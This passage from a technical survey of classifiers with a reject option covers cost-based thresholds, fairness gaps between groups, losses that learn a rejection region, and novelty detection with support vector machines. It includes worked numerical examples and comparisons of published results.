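*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that all three aims lead to the same form of rule when the probabilities are known. The rule uses the best available classifier, accepts every case whose chance of error is below a cut-off, and rejects every case above it. It may have to accept a share of the cases exactly at the cut-off at random.

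Suppose 600 cases have a 2% chance of error, 300 have 10% and 100 have 40%. If the average error rate among accepted cases is capped at 4%, the best rule accepts the first group and 200 cases from the second, with 32 expected errors among the 800. If rejections are capped at 20% instead, the best rule accepts the same 800 cases. If each rejection counts as 0.10 of an error, the best rule accepts the first group and rejects the third, and it makes no difference whether it accepts or rejects the second. The cut-off is 10% in all three, so a rule that guarantees an average error rate of 4% can still accept cases with a 10% chance of error.

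The aims have different consequences if the population changes and the designer recalculates the rule. Suppose 100 of the hardest cases replace 100 of the easiest. Keeping the error rate on accepted cases at 4% now means rejecting a third of all cases, while keeping rejections at 20% raises that error rate to 5%. If the price stays the same, the cut-off remains at 10%, but neither the error rate nor the rejection rate has a limit.

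### When class proportions change

A classifier developed on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients may later screen a population in which only 5% are sick. Even if scores within each group are distributed as before, each score now corresponds to a different probability that the patient is sick.

A case with a 76% probability under equal classes has odds of 0.76/0.24, or 3.17 to 1. In the new population, the odds are 3.17 × 0.05/0.95, or 0.167 to 1, which is a probability of 14%. Its score on the probability curve used earlier is 0.58, which is above the upper threshold of 0.42, so the frozen classifier still predicts the positive class. That prediction is now wrong for six out of seven such cases.

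Neither the rejection rate nor the overall error rate has to reveal the problem. Suppose 60% of the cases in each class score beyond the correct threshold, 3% score beyond the wrong one, and the classifier rejects the rest. For 1,000 cases:

| | Equal classes | 5% positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive predictions, wrong / all | 15 / 315 | 28.5 / 58.5 |
| Negative predictions, wrong / all | 15 / 315 | 1.5 / 571.5 |
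| Accepted-case error | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Rejection rate | 37% | 37% |

Nearly half the positive predictions are now wrong, up from one in 21, so a guarantee for positive predictions no longer holds. The conformal guarantee for each true class still holds, because the share of healthy patients who score above the upper threshold is still only 3%.

If the designer knows the new class proportions, they can correct for them by moving the score thresholds. With the earlier probability thresholds of 70% and 6%, the upper score threshold moves from 0.42 to 1.90 and the lower one from −1.38 to 0.10. The classifier then predicts the negative class even for positive scores below 0.10. This correction fails if the distribution of scores within a class has also changed, for example because the new patients are at an earlier stage of the disease.

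### Accuracy gaps between groups

Class proportions can also differ between groups within one population. Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, simulated men and women whose features had the same distribution within each class. Half the men belonged to the positive class, and the share of women who did varied from 15% to 85%. Applying the same rule to both groups kept the overall share of wrong predictions at the 10% target, but the rates for men and women differed more as their class proportions diverged. This happened even when the rule used the exact class probabilities.

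In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found larger gaps in neural networks trained on five collections of images and text. In each collection, a feature that usually accompanied one class misled the network about a smaller group. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube. It then misses untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

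Rejecting the least confident predictions raised average accuracy on all five collections. On one collection of sentence pairs, rejecting half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy in the worst group fell as rejections increased. Blond men, usually the worst group, appeared in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

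Jones and colleagues explain this using the distribution of confidence within a group, counting confidence as positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. (They call this signed confidence the margin. Unlike the margin of a support vector classifier, it varies from case to case.) A rejection threshold removes the middle of the distribution, leaving confident correct predictions on the right and confident errors on the left.

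Their theorem covers symmetric distributions that are left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of the share of cases below a given value bends downwards everywhere up to the mean. Bell curves satisfy this. For such a group, raising the threshold always improves accuracy if at least half the predictions were correct without rejection, and always reduces it otherwise. Three bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 illustrate the result:

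| Mean signed confidence | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy after rejecting confidence below 1 | Share rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 71% | 66% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 29% | 66% |

The first two groups improve, but the gap between them grows from 22 points to 24. The third group gets worse because the confident predictions for it are mostly wrong.

Jones and colleagues also compare each classifier with a reference that makes the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but spreads the rejections over the groups at random. When both the worst group and the others are more than 50% accurate, the worst group can do as well as this reference only if the ratio of its density of cases near zero confidence to that of the others is at least as large as the ratio of their error rates. The second group in the table has 2.4 times the error rate of the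 first but only 1.6 times the density of cases at zero, so it does worse than the reference. In two collections, the worst group's accuracy was above 50% and rose, then fell, as rejections increased. The theorems do not cover this pattern, because the group's distribution leaned to the left.

These experiments used neural networks, but the argument depends only on how a confidence measure ranks cases within each group, so distance from a hyperplane can have the same fault. Plotting the score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1, for each group of held-out cases would show whether it does.

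### Training and thresholds for separate groups

Jones and colleagues' own remedy was to change the classifier, by training networks to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any rejection, and rejecting cases then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five collections. The method requires a group label for each training case, and it cannot repair a classifier already in use.

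In *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) prove that rejection improves performance in every group when the classifier's learned representation satisfies sufficiency. This means that once the representation of a case is known, the case's group adds no information about its class.

Thresholds set after training can instead differ between groups. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) let the designer fix a rejection rate for each group, and they require every group to have the same share of positive predictions among its accepted cases. The most accurate rule under these conditions rejects cases whose class probability falls within a band, and the band's centre and width both depend on the group. Estimating the bands requires only unlabelled cases. With two groups and 1,000 unlabelled cases from each,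 their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that each group's rejection rate is within about eight percentage points of its target.

On German credit records, declining to classify 1% of applicants was enough to make the shares of positive predictions for men and women much more equal while keeping the original classifier's accuracy. However, equal shares of positive predictions don't guarantee equal error rates. If a disease is twice as common among older patients, a rule that gives both age groups the same share of positive predictions must either misclassify some patients or reject patients selectively so that the difference doesn't show among those it classifies.

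Rava and colleagues control errors directly. For each new case, they place a threshold at its score and use held-out members of the same group to estimate what share of the predictions beyond that threshold would be wrong. The classifier accepts the case if the estimated share is within the target. They tested this on records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, predicting who would reoffend within two years. When the same rule applied to everyone, the share of wrong predictions among people predicted to reoffend was below the target for Black defendants and above it for everyone else. The group-specific rule met the target for both groups with almost no extra rejections.

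This amounts to a different score threshold for each group. Rava and colleagues prefer to adjust the scores and apply a single threshold, partly because openly using different thresholds can raise concerns about discrimination. The choice between these methods is hard to avoid because, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes, a single threshold typically cannot satisfy any of the three most prominent fairness criteria.

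Rejection rates can also be even across one characteristic but not another. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which studies models of students' learning, a common threshold rejected about 20% of predictions overall and 19–22% for each gender. By school year, it rejected 15–18% for the younger pupils and 22–29% for the older ones. The paper attributes the difference between years to harder cases, and adds that a strict limit for each year would need separate thresholds.

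Guaranteeing an error rate for each group separately requires enough labelled cases from every group. With 15 accepted cases from a small group and no errors among them, the 95% upper limit on that group's error rate is 18%. If a hospital wants 95% confidence that the limits for ten such groups all hold at once, each limit rises to 30%.

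## Rejection regions learned during training

Setting a rejection threshold after training does not change the hyperplane. Fumera and Roli (2002), in *Support Vector Machines with Embedded Reject Option*, argued that training should determine the rejection region as well as the hyperplane. Later methods learn the region during training with less computation, but they have not consistently outperformed thresholds set afterward.

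### Fumera and Roli's argument

Fumera and Roli start from structural risk minimisation, a principle behind the support vector classifier. The risk of a classifier is the expected cost of its decisions on new cases. Nobody can measure it directly, so the principle favours the classifier with the lowest upper bound on it, which combines the errors on the training data with a penalty for complexity. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

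1. A designer should choose the classifier with the lowest risk in actual use.
2. If the classifier can reject cases, its risk depends on the rejection region as well as the hyperplane.
3. The best hyperplane for a classifier that never rejects need not be the best for one that does.
4. Training should therefore choose the hyperplane and the region together.

An invented example shows how the third premise can be true. Suppose a rejection counts as 0.2 of an error and two hyperplanes are available for 1,000 cases. The first makes 80 errors, spread evenly over all distances. The second makes 100, all among the 200 cases nearest to it. Without rejection, the first is better. But its chance of error is 8% at every distance, so rejecting cases would only raise its total loss above 80. With the second, rejecting the nearest 200 cases adds a loss of 40 and leaves no errors. A designer who trains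 first and sets thresholds later would pick the first hyperplane and end up with twice the total loss.

Each premise is open to an objection. The first is sound as an aim, but training only approximates it, using a substitute loss and a limited sample. A method that minimises a convenient substitute exactly can end up with a lower risk than one that targets the right quantity but minimises it poorly. The rejection cost may also be unknown during training, or change later, for example when a hospital hires more specialists. Adjusting two thresholds is quick, whereas changing a learned region requires training a new classifier.

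The second premise is true, but it does not imply that the two must be chosen together. A designer who knew the class probabilities could apply Chow's rule at any rejection cost without refitting. With a flexible model that estimates those probabilities well, a designer can do nearly the same.

The third premise is only that the best hyperplane *need not* be the same, so how much is lost in practice remains open. But for the ordinary hinge loss, Wegkamp and Yuan (2011) note in *Support vector machines with a reject option* that no positive threshold on the theoretically ideal score gives the optimal rule. That score is +1 or −1 for almost every case, so a threshold below 1 rejects practically nothing and a higher one rejects everything, although scores learned from real training sets vary more.

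Fumera and Roli devised a new training problem and an algorithm to solve it, and preliminary results on character recognition showed a better trade-off between errors and rejections. Grandvalet and colleagues object that the method needs much more computation and loses convexity and sparsity (dependence on a limited set of support vectors). Without convexity, training can stop at a poor solution because no small change improves it. Rocha Neto and colleagues gave this as the reason Fumera and Roli's method did worse than the alternatives on the vertebral column data. Sousa and Cardoso also got weaker results with the method, using code that Fumera had supplied, but said they might have used the code incorrectly.

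### A hinge loss with a second bend

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, kept the problem convex by changing only the loss. Write z for the score multiplied by the true label, so that z is negative when the sign of the score is wrong, and r for the rejection cost. Their loss is

φ(z) = 1 − a·z if z < 0

φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1

φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1

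with a = (1 − r)/r. On the correct side of the hyperplane this is the ordinary hinge loss. On the wrong side it is steeper, and it becomes steeper still as rejection gets cheaper. With a rejection cost of 0.2 the slope is 4, and with a cost of 0.5, where rejection is pointless, the slope is 1 and the ordinary hinge loss returns.

The extra bend gives training a reason to place doubtful cases at a score of zero. For cases with class probability p, the expected loss is p/r at a score of −1, exactly 1 at a score of 0, and (1 − p)/r at a score of +1. The expected loss is made up of straight lines that meet at these three scores, so one of the three is always a minimum. With r = 0.2:

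| Class probability | Loss at −1 | Loss at 0 | Loss at +1 | Best score | Best score, ordinary hinge loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1 | 4.50 | −1 | −1 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 1 | 3.50 | 0 | −1 |
| 55% | 2.75 | 1 | 2.25 | 0 | +1 |
| 75% | 3.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | +1 |
| 85% | 4.25 | 1 | 0.75 | +1 | +1 |
| 99% | 4.95 | 1 | 0.05 | +1 | +1 |

The best score changes from −1 to 0 at a class probability of 20% and from 0 to +1 at 80%. At exactly 20%, every score from −1 to 0 is equally good, and at exactly 80%, every score from 0 to +1 is. These are the limits in Chow's rule, because multiplying the three losses by r gives p, r and 1 − p, the expected penalties for a negative prediction, a rejection and a positive prediction.

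The classifier still needs a threshold, because scores learned from limited data fall between these three values. Bartlett and Wegkamp reject a case when its score lies within δ of zero. They prove that the classifier's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a fixed multiple of the excess in the new loss. The multiple is r/δ for δ up to ½, and 1 for larger δ up to 1 − r. Its smallest value is 2r, at δ = ½, which is 0.4 in this example. So the designer can fix the thresholds at −½ and ½ before training, and training then adjusts the scores to suit them.

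The new loss is the sum of the ordinary hinge loss and a second convex term,

φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) + ((1 − 2r)/r) · max(0, −z)

which makes training a standard convex problem with one extra variable for each case. Bartlett and Wegkamp also show that the cost can approach its minimum faster than one over the square root of the number of training cases. This requires few cases to have class probabilities close to r or 1 − r, where the decision between predicting and rejecting is hardest.

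Wegkamp and Yuan later combined this loss with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights instead of the squared length of w. This penalty tends to make many weights exactly zero, which helps when a dataset has many features and few cases.

### Unequal costs

Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss penalizes both kinds of error equally. Grandvalet and colleagues extended the idea to the four costs in their decision table, which determine a lower and an upper threshold on the class probability, p− and p+. They started from logistic regression, whose loss for a positive case is log(1 + exp(−f(x))), but kept its probability estimates accurate only at these two thresholds, because estimating every probability accurately would sacrifice sparsity.

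Their double hinge loss therefore replaces the logistic curve with two of its tangents, one touching it where the estimated probability is p− and the other where it is p+, and sets the loss to zero where both tangents are negative. For a positive case it is

max( H(p−) − (1 − p−)·f(x), H(p+) − (1 − p+)·f(x), 0 )

and for a negative case

max( H(p+) + p+·f(x), H(p−) + p−·f(x), 0 )

where H(p) = −p·log(p) − (1 − p)·log(1 − p).

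The earlier example had costs of 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 0.3 for a rejection, which gave limits of 6% and 70%. The loss is then max(0.227 − 0.94f, 0.611 − 0.30f, 0) for a positive case and max(0.611 + 0.70f, 0.227 + 0.06f, 0) for a negative one. Once again the expected loss has its minimum at one of three scores:

| Class probability | Loss at −3.78 | Loss at −0.60 | Loss at 2.04 | Decision |
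| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.98 | negative |
| 12% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 1.79 | reject |
| 50% | 1.89 | 0.49 | 1.02 | reject |
| 80% | 3.03 | 0.67 | 0.41 | positive |

The decisions match those in the earlier cost table. The thresholds, at −2.75 and 0.85, separate the three scores. The scores of cases that the classifier should reject are pulled towards −0.60, because the high cost of a false negative shifts the whole band to the negative side.

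Grandvalet and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently rich kernel and enough data, the resulting rule reaches the lowest possible risk. Training is still a quadratic optimization problem, much like training an ordinary support vector machine. Their algorithm starts with a guess about which training cases lie on each straight piece of the loss or at a bend, solves the small system of equations this gives, and corrects the guess until nothing changes, which always takes a finite number of steps.

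When both errors have the same cost, this loss is a rescaled version of Bartlett and Wegkamp's and produces equivalent scores, but the thresholds differ. On Bartlett and Wegkamp's scale, Grandvalet and colleagues' threshold is about 0.5 for a rejection cost of 0.24 and 0.13 for a rejection cost of 0.45.

Both losses keep growing as a misclassified case gets farther from the hyperplane, although an error costs 1 at any distance. The ordinary hinge loss has the same weakness in milder form. With a rejection cost of 0.2, a mislabelled case with z = −5 has an ordinary hinge loss of 6 and a Bartlett–Wegkamp loss of 21, so a few outliers can move the hyperplane a long way. *Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier* (Manwani, Desai and colleagues, 2013) adds that both losses slope inside the rejection region, where the true cost is constant. It proposes a loss that follows the true cost more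 closely, and reports that this loss performed better than earlier methods on synthetic and benchmark data. But the new loss lacks the convexity that Bartlett and Wegkamp had restored.

### Two copies of every case

Sousa and Cardoso left the loss alone and changed the training data. They treat rejection as a middle class between negative and positive. The classifier then needs two parallel boundaries, one separating negative predictions from everything else and the other separating positive predictions from everything else. Their method finds both with an ordinary two-class support vector classifier:

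1. Make two copies of every training case.
2. Add one feature, with the value 0 in the first copy and a positive constant h in the second.
3. Keep the original label on both copies, but give them different weights in the training loss.
4. Train one classifier on the doubled data.
5. Copy each new case in the same way and classify both copies. If they receive the same class, predict it. Otherwise, reject the case.

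For a rejection cost of 0.2, suitable weights are:

| | First copy | Second copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative case | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Positive case | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A positive case that the classifier rejects is on the wrong side only in the second copy, for a loss of 0.2. If the classifier calls it negative, it is on the wrong side in both copies, for a loss of 1. The two boundaries therefore belong at the same limits as in Chow's rule. If p is the probability that a case is positive, the first boundary belongs where 0.8p equals 0.2(1 − p), at p = 20%, and the second where 0.2p equals 0.8(1 − p), at p = 80%.

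The two boundaries are parallel because both copies share the weights of the original features. The added feature only shifts the score, by its weight times h. In the example with w = (−0.8, 2), suppose the intercept is 0.35, h is 1 and the added feature has a weight of −0.6. The case (0.0526, 0.3), whose original score was 0.61, now scores 0.91 in the first copy and 0.31 in the second, so the prediction is positive. The case (1, 0.3), originally at −0.15, scores 0.15 and −0.45, so the classifier rejects it. Thresholds of −0.3 and 0.3 on the original score would give the same rejection band.

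Because training keeps all weights small, including the one on the added feature, the objective gains a term equal to half the squared gap between the two intercepts, divided by h². This term is negligible when h is large, but a small h heavily penalises a wide rejection region, whatever the rejection cost.

The method works with existing software, and its boundaries cannot cross. Sousa and Cardoso also applied it to neural networks. The method also extends to more than two ordered classes. For example, if surgeons grade a result as excellent, good, fair or poor, the method needs three rejection regions, one between each pair of neighbouring grades, and so six copies of each case.

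### A separate rejection function

All of these methods still reject a band of scores. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri give a one-feature example in which a band is the wrong region to reject. The best boundary lies at a point θ, but the classifier should reject the cases below some lower point η, far out on the negative side.

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 cases lie below η, half of them positive and half negative. Another 400 lie between η and θ, all negative, and the remaining 400 are above θ, all positive. Each rejection has a loss of 0.2.

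| Rule | Errors | Rejections | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary at θ, no rejection | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Band from the lowest score up to θ | 0 | 600 | 120 |
| Reject only below η | 0 | 200 | 40 |

Learning the band during training would not help, because no single band on a linear score does better than the first row. The bent hinge, the double hinge and data replication all fail in the same way as thresholds set after training. A kernel could solve the problem by scoring the mixed cases near zero and the cases between η and θ strongly negative. The counterexample therefore applies when the score comes from a restricted family, such as linear functions.

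Cortes and colleagues instead learn two functions at once: a score f(x), whose sign gives the class, and a rejection function g(x), which rejects a case when it is zero or negative. The loss they minimise for a case with label y is

max( 1 + ½(g(x) − y·f(x)), r·(1 − g(x)/(1 − 2r)), 0 )

The first term is large when the classifier misclassifies a case it accepts. The second grows as g falls, so it penalizes rejection. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the best values for a probably positive case are f = 2.6 and g = 0.6, with an expected loss of 2.6(1 − p). For a doubtful case, they are f = 0 and g = −0.96, with a loss of 0.52. The two losses are equal when p is 80%, so in the ideal case this method also matches Chow's rule.

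The loss is convex in both functions together, and each function can have its own kernel. For example, if g uses the features, their squares and their products, the rejection region can be an ellipsoid anywhere in the input space. The designer has to choose two kernels and two complexity penalties instead of one of each.

### Comparisons with thresholds set afterwards

Grandvalet and colleagues compared their method with what they call a naive one, an ordinary support vector classifier with a symmetric rejection band chosen by cross-validation. They used four medical datasets, Gaussian kernels and a rejection cost of 0.45, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives the cost per 100 test cases, with the rejection rate in brackets.

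| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, later thresholds | Double hinge, Grandvalet's thresholds | Double hinge, Bartlett and Wegkamp's thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 2.9 (0.7%) | 2.9 (1.2%) | 3.5 (3.9%) |
| Liver | 28.9 (3.3%) | 28.8 (7.9%) | 30.9 (34.5%) |
| Thyroid | 4.1 (0.9%) | 3.7 (2.1%) | 4.4 (6.1%) |
| Diabetes | 23.7 (7.5%) | 23.1 (6.9%) | 24.7 (24.3%) |

The methods are statistically indistinguishable. On the diabetes data, the difference of 0.6 between the first two columns amounts to about one error in a test set of 154 women, and the results varied by more than that from one split to the next. The choice of threshold had a larger effect than the choice of loss function. Bartlett and Wegkamp's wider band rejected a third of the liver patients and still performed slightly worse.

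This was a weak test of the idea, however, because at a rejection cost of 0.45, rejecting a case that is equally likely to belong to either class reduces the expected loss by only 0.05 of the cost of an error. Even a perfect rejection region could not have helped much. Grandvalet and colleagues report that lower rejection costs produced no significant advantage either, but they point out that equal error costs favour the naive method, which then has only one threshold to estimate. The double hinge was designed for unequal error costs, and they had not finished testing it under those conditions.

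On the vertebral column data, Rocha Neto and colleagues compared data replication with thresholds set after training and with two separate classifiers, all linear. These are the costs per 100 patients after training on 80% of the data, again obtained by subtracting the printed figures from 100:

| Rejection cost | Later thresholds | Data replication | Two classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
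| 0.24 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 13.7 |
| 0.48 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 17.7 |

Thresholds set after training performed slightly better than data replication when the rejection cost was low, and slightly worse when it was high. With 40% of the data used for training and a rejection cost of 0.48, data replication had a cost of 16.5, compared with 17.9 for thresholds set after training. An ordinary classifier that never rejected a case did better than both, with a cost of 15.0.

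Sousa and Cardoso's own experiments were more favourable to data replication, which came out ahead overall on their accuracy-rejection curves. They used two artificial datasets and a dataset of 960 records on the cosmetic results of breast cancer treatment, and repeated each test over 100 random splits.

Cortes and colleagues report the clearest gains, on seven public datasets. They compared their method with Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss and chose its threshold on validation data. With a rejection cost of 0.25, the average cost per case and the rejection rate were:

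| Dataset | Bent hinge | Separate rejection function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cod | 0.176 (18.6%) | 0.098 (2.4%) |
| Skin | 0.158 (9.3%) | 0.043 (5.2%) |
| Banknotes | 0.061 (6.6%) | 0.030 (3.6%) |
| Haberman | 0.261 (87.5%) | 0.211 (43.9%) |
| Pima diabetes | 0.241 (5.5%) | 0.171 (70.0%) |
| Australian | 0.115 (13.6%) | 0.111 (17.2%) |
| Liver | 0.236 (39.7%) | 0.248 (98.0%) |

They found the improvement significant on the first five datasets. The diabetes figure must be wrong, because rejecting 70% of cases at 0.25 each already costs 0.175. The printed error and rejection rates imply a cost of 0.218, which is still an improvement but only a third as large as the one reported. On the liver data, the new method rejected nearly everyone.

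Cortes and colleagues also adjusted the bent hinge's threshold so that both methods rejected the same share of cases, and their own method again made fewer errors. One of these figures is impossible too. On the Australian data, the error rate reportedly rose from 8.1% to 34.9% when the share of cases rejected rose from 13.6% to 17.2%. Rejecting a few more cases cannot add errors, and dividing by slightly fewer accepted cases could raise the rate only slightly.

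On the cod and skin data, much of the gain comes from a better classifier rather than from the choice of cases to reject. For cod, the new method misclassified 9.2% of all cases and rejected 2.4%. Even if it had misclassified every rejected case too, its total would have been 11.6%, below the 13.0% that the bent hinge misclassified after rejecting 18.6%. The better classifier would follow from Fumera and Roli's argument if the rejection function frees the score from fitting hopeless cases, but a wider choice of kernels could have the same effect. The published table has no ordinary support vector classifier with thresholds set after training. Cortes and colleagues say only that the bent hinge did better than the ordinary hinge loss in their tests, which Grandvalet and colleagues' results do not support.

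A flexible rejection function can be learned after the classifier has been trained, as Franc and Prusa's learned measure of doubt is. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc and colleagues compared two measures of this kind with the scores of support vector classifiers on 11 problems. They ranked the methods by the area under the curve of accepted-case error, with rank 1 for the lowest area. The best learned measure had an average rank of 1.09, compared with 2.82 for the classifier's own score. On a letter recognition dataset the area fell from 10.2% to 6.1%, and on a forest cover dataset from 25.7% to 17.8%.

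This suggests that much of the benefit comes from not tying the rejection region to the hyperplane, whether or not the classifier is trained at the same time. None of these experiments separates the two effects, which would require learning the same rejection function on the same data with and without training the classifier alongside it. A designer with a working classifier therefore has more reason to start by learning a rejection function than by retraining the classifier with a new loss.

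### Refitting without the rejected cases

A middle course is to set the thresholds after training, remove the cases that fall between them, and train again on the rest. This addresses the first drawback that Hendrickx and colleagues named for thresholds set after training, which is that training effort goes into fitting cases that the classifier will reject.

Zhang and Metaxas, in *RO-SVM*, used an iterative method to classify photographs. They accepted Fumera and Roli's argument and formulated a joint training problem, but could not solve it efficiently. Instead, they alternated between fitting a hyperplane and dropping the examples closest to it until the labels stopped changing. Each example was a small patch of a photograph, and only whole photographs had known labels. The method was 89.4% accurate at distinguishing pictures of African villages from pictures of food, compared with 60.1%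 and 63.6% for two methods that used every patch. Because it rejected patches but still classified every photograph, the result shows the value of ignoring uninformative training examples and provides little evidence about withholding predictions.

Sousa, Da Rocha Neto and colleagues (2014), in *Reject option paradigm for the reduction of support vectors*, discarded rejected and misclassified cases to get a classifier with fewer support vectors, which needs less memory and computation.

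Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, tested a single refit on simulated data with two features. In the main group of cases, a steep line separated the classes. A smaller group, 9% of the total, followed an almost flat line and served as noise. They first trained a linear support vector classifier on all the cases and chose the narrowest rejection interval for its scores, subject to a penalty for errors outside it. They then trained a new classifier on the cases outside the interval.

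| Training data | Angle of the boundary to the horizontal |
| --- | --- |
| True boundary of the main group | 79° |
| All cases | 9° |
| Cases left after rejection | 76° |
| Main group only | 77° |

The angles follow from the average weights over 1,000 simulations. The noise almost completely determined the first boundary, and removing the rejected cases produced a nearly correct one.

Wei and colleagues constructed this example to show when refitting helps, and they warn that the gain can be marginal on other data. They also prove that refitting is unnecessary if the class probability rises steadily with the score, and symmetrically around the point where it equals one half. The best rejection interval is then centred on that point, which is also the best cut-off without rejection. Refitting is most promising when the doubtful cases come from a different source than the rest, such as a faulty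 instrument or a careless recorder.

Refitting the classifier also changes its scores, so the old thresholds no longer apply. The designer has to set new ones on held-out data that still contain the difficult cases. If the first step has also removed those cases from the held-out data, the classifier will look more accurate than it is, and the new rejection region will be too narrow.

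## Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

The position of the rejection region depends on the training data, whether a designer sets the region after training or the classifier learns it during training. A new input may not resemble those data. A sensor may fail, a value may arrive in the wrong unit, or someone may alter the input to obtain a particular prediction. Such inputs can land far from the hyperplane, where a distance threshold accepts every input.

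### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to withhold a prediction. Ambiguity rejection applies when the input falls in a region where the classifier cannot recover the relation between features and class, because the classes overlap there or the boundary has the wrong shape. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection applies when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Such inputs can result from broken sensors, deliberate manipulation, or drift, which is a change in the data after training.

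A support vector classifier learns how the class depends on the features, but not which inputs are common, so an input's distance from the decision boundary can indicate that it is ambiguous but not that it is unfamiliar. The earlier classifier with w = (−0.8, 2) and b = 0.05 illustrates this. Its two features lie between 0 and 1 in the training data, and its thresholds are −0.3 and 0.3.

| Input | Score | Distance from hyperplane | Decision |
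| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.0526, 0.3), an ordinary case | 0.61 | 0.28 | positive |
| (0.0526, 3), a misplaced decimal point | 6.01 | 2.79 | positive |
| (5.0526, 2.3), far outside the training data | 0.61 | 0.28 | positive |

An ordinary case can score at most 2.05, and the misplaced decimal point gives a score almost three times that. With the constants used earlier, Platt's curve converts this score to a class probability above 99.999%.

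One remedy, mentioned by Hendrickx and colleagues as a way to add novelty rejection to a support vector classifier, is to reject inputs too far from the hyperplane as well as those too close to it. A cap of 2.05 on the score would catch the decimal error but miss the third input, which is far from the first in a direction parallel to the hyperplane and therefore has the same score. There is one such direction with two features, and there are 99 independent ones with 100 features.

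A classifier with a radial basis function kernel may still fail to reject unfamiliar inputs. The kernel's value falls towards zero as an input moves away from every support vector, so the score approaches the intercept b. The classifier therefore rejects all very distant inputs if b lies between the thresholds, and otherwise assigns them all to the same class. Training does not require b to lie between the thresholds, so either can happen.

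### A second test for familiarity

A more dependable remedy is a separate model that checks whether an input resembles the training data before the classifier processes it. This filter works with any classifier, including one already in use. Since it has no access to the classifier's output, it cannot learn where the classifier makes mistakes, and designers typically use it only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

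A common choice is the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single group of cases. With n training cases and φ(x) for the transformed features, it minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) · Σᵢ max(0, ρ − w·φ(xᵢ))

over w and ρ, and treats an input as familiar if w·φ(x) is at least ρ. The constant ν is an upper limit on the share of training cases that fall outside the boundary. With a radial basis function kernel, w·φ(x) falls to zero far from the data, so the model rejects distant inputs in every direction as long as ρ is positive.

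The filter also rejects some ordinary cases, roughly 50 of every 1,000 if ν is 5%. If ten novel inputs arrive alongside those 1,000 cases and the filter catches all ten, only one in six of its rejections is novel, and the classifier could have handled most of the others.

Two one-class models, one for each class, can also replace the ordinary classifier, a design Hanczar and Sebag used in 2014. If an input falls inside only one boundary, the system predicts that boundary's class. It rejects an input as ambiguous if it falls inside both boundaries and as novel if it falls outside both. The input (5.0526, 2.3) would fall outside both if each boundary closely enclosed its class.

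The two kinds of rejection are linked, because enlarging the boundaries reduces novelty rejections but increases the overlap. The overlap is also a crude measure of ambiguity. Each model learns only where its own class occurs, so the system may reject inputs in a region where 95% of cases are positive, although Chow's rule would predict the positive class there at a rejection cost of 0.2. An ordinary classifier with two thresholds handles ambiguity more precisely, and a one-class filter placed before it can reject novel inputs.

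The system rejects an input that fails either the novelty test or the test of distance from the hyperplane, so the order of the tests doesn't affect which inputs it rejects. The order matters when the reason for rejection decides what happens next. An input can fail both tests, and a designer who wants a broken sensor repaired should run the novelty test first so that the system treats such an input as novel.

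Hendrickx and colleagues also require that other novelty tests be able to produce scores above the highest score in the training data. Otherwise, the designer must choose between rejecting some training cases and rejecting nothing.

### Shifted data

A classifier can still label some unfamiliar inputs correctly. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) considers three sources of error together: ordinary inputs, inputs from a class the classifier does not know, and inputs from known classes whose features have shifted. For example, a classifier trained to tell two skin diseases apart always mislabels a photograph of a third disease, but it may correctly label a photograph of a known disease taken with a new camera.

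Liang and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong aim if the purpose is reliable predictions. Even a perfect detector would accept familiar photographs that the classifier mislabels, and it would reject photographs from a new camera that the classifier labels correctly. They propose rejecting any input the classifier is likely to get wrong, regardless of the cause.

Liang and colleagues designed two confidence measures for neural networks, based on the raw outputs and inspired by the idea of a margin. These were more reliable than the usual measures, which first convert the outputs to probabilities, even under moderate shifts. Distance from a hyperplane is a measure of the same type, so it may remain useful when inputs change only a little. Their results don't support using it for extreme inputs like those in the table, because they assume that an earlier step has already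 removed outliers.

### What the region guarantees against manipulation

The rejection region of a linear classifier does give one guarantee that holds for any input, familiar or not. Suppose the classifier accepts an input x as negative, so that f(x) < t−. Someone changes it by a vector d, and the classifier accepts the result as positive, so that f(x + d) > t+. The change has raised the score by w·d, which must exceed t+ − t−. But w·d is at most ‖w‖ times the length of d, so

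‖d‖ > (t+ − t−) / ‖w‖

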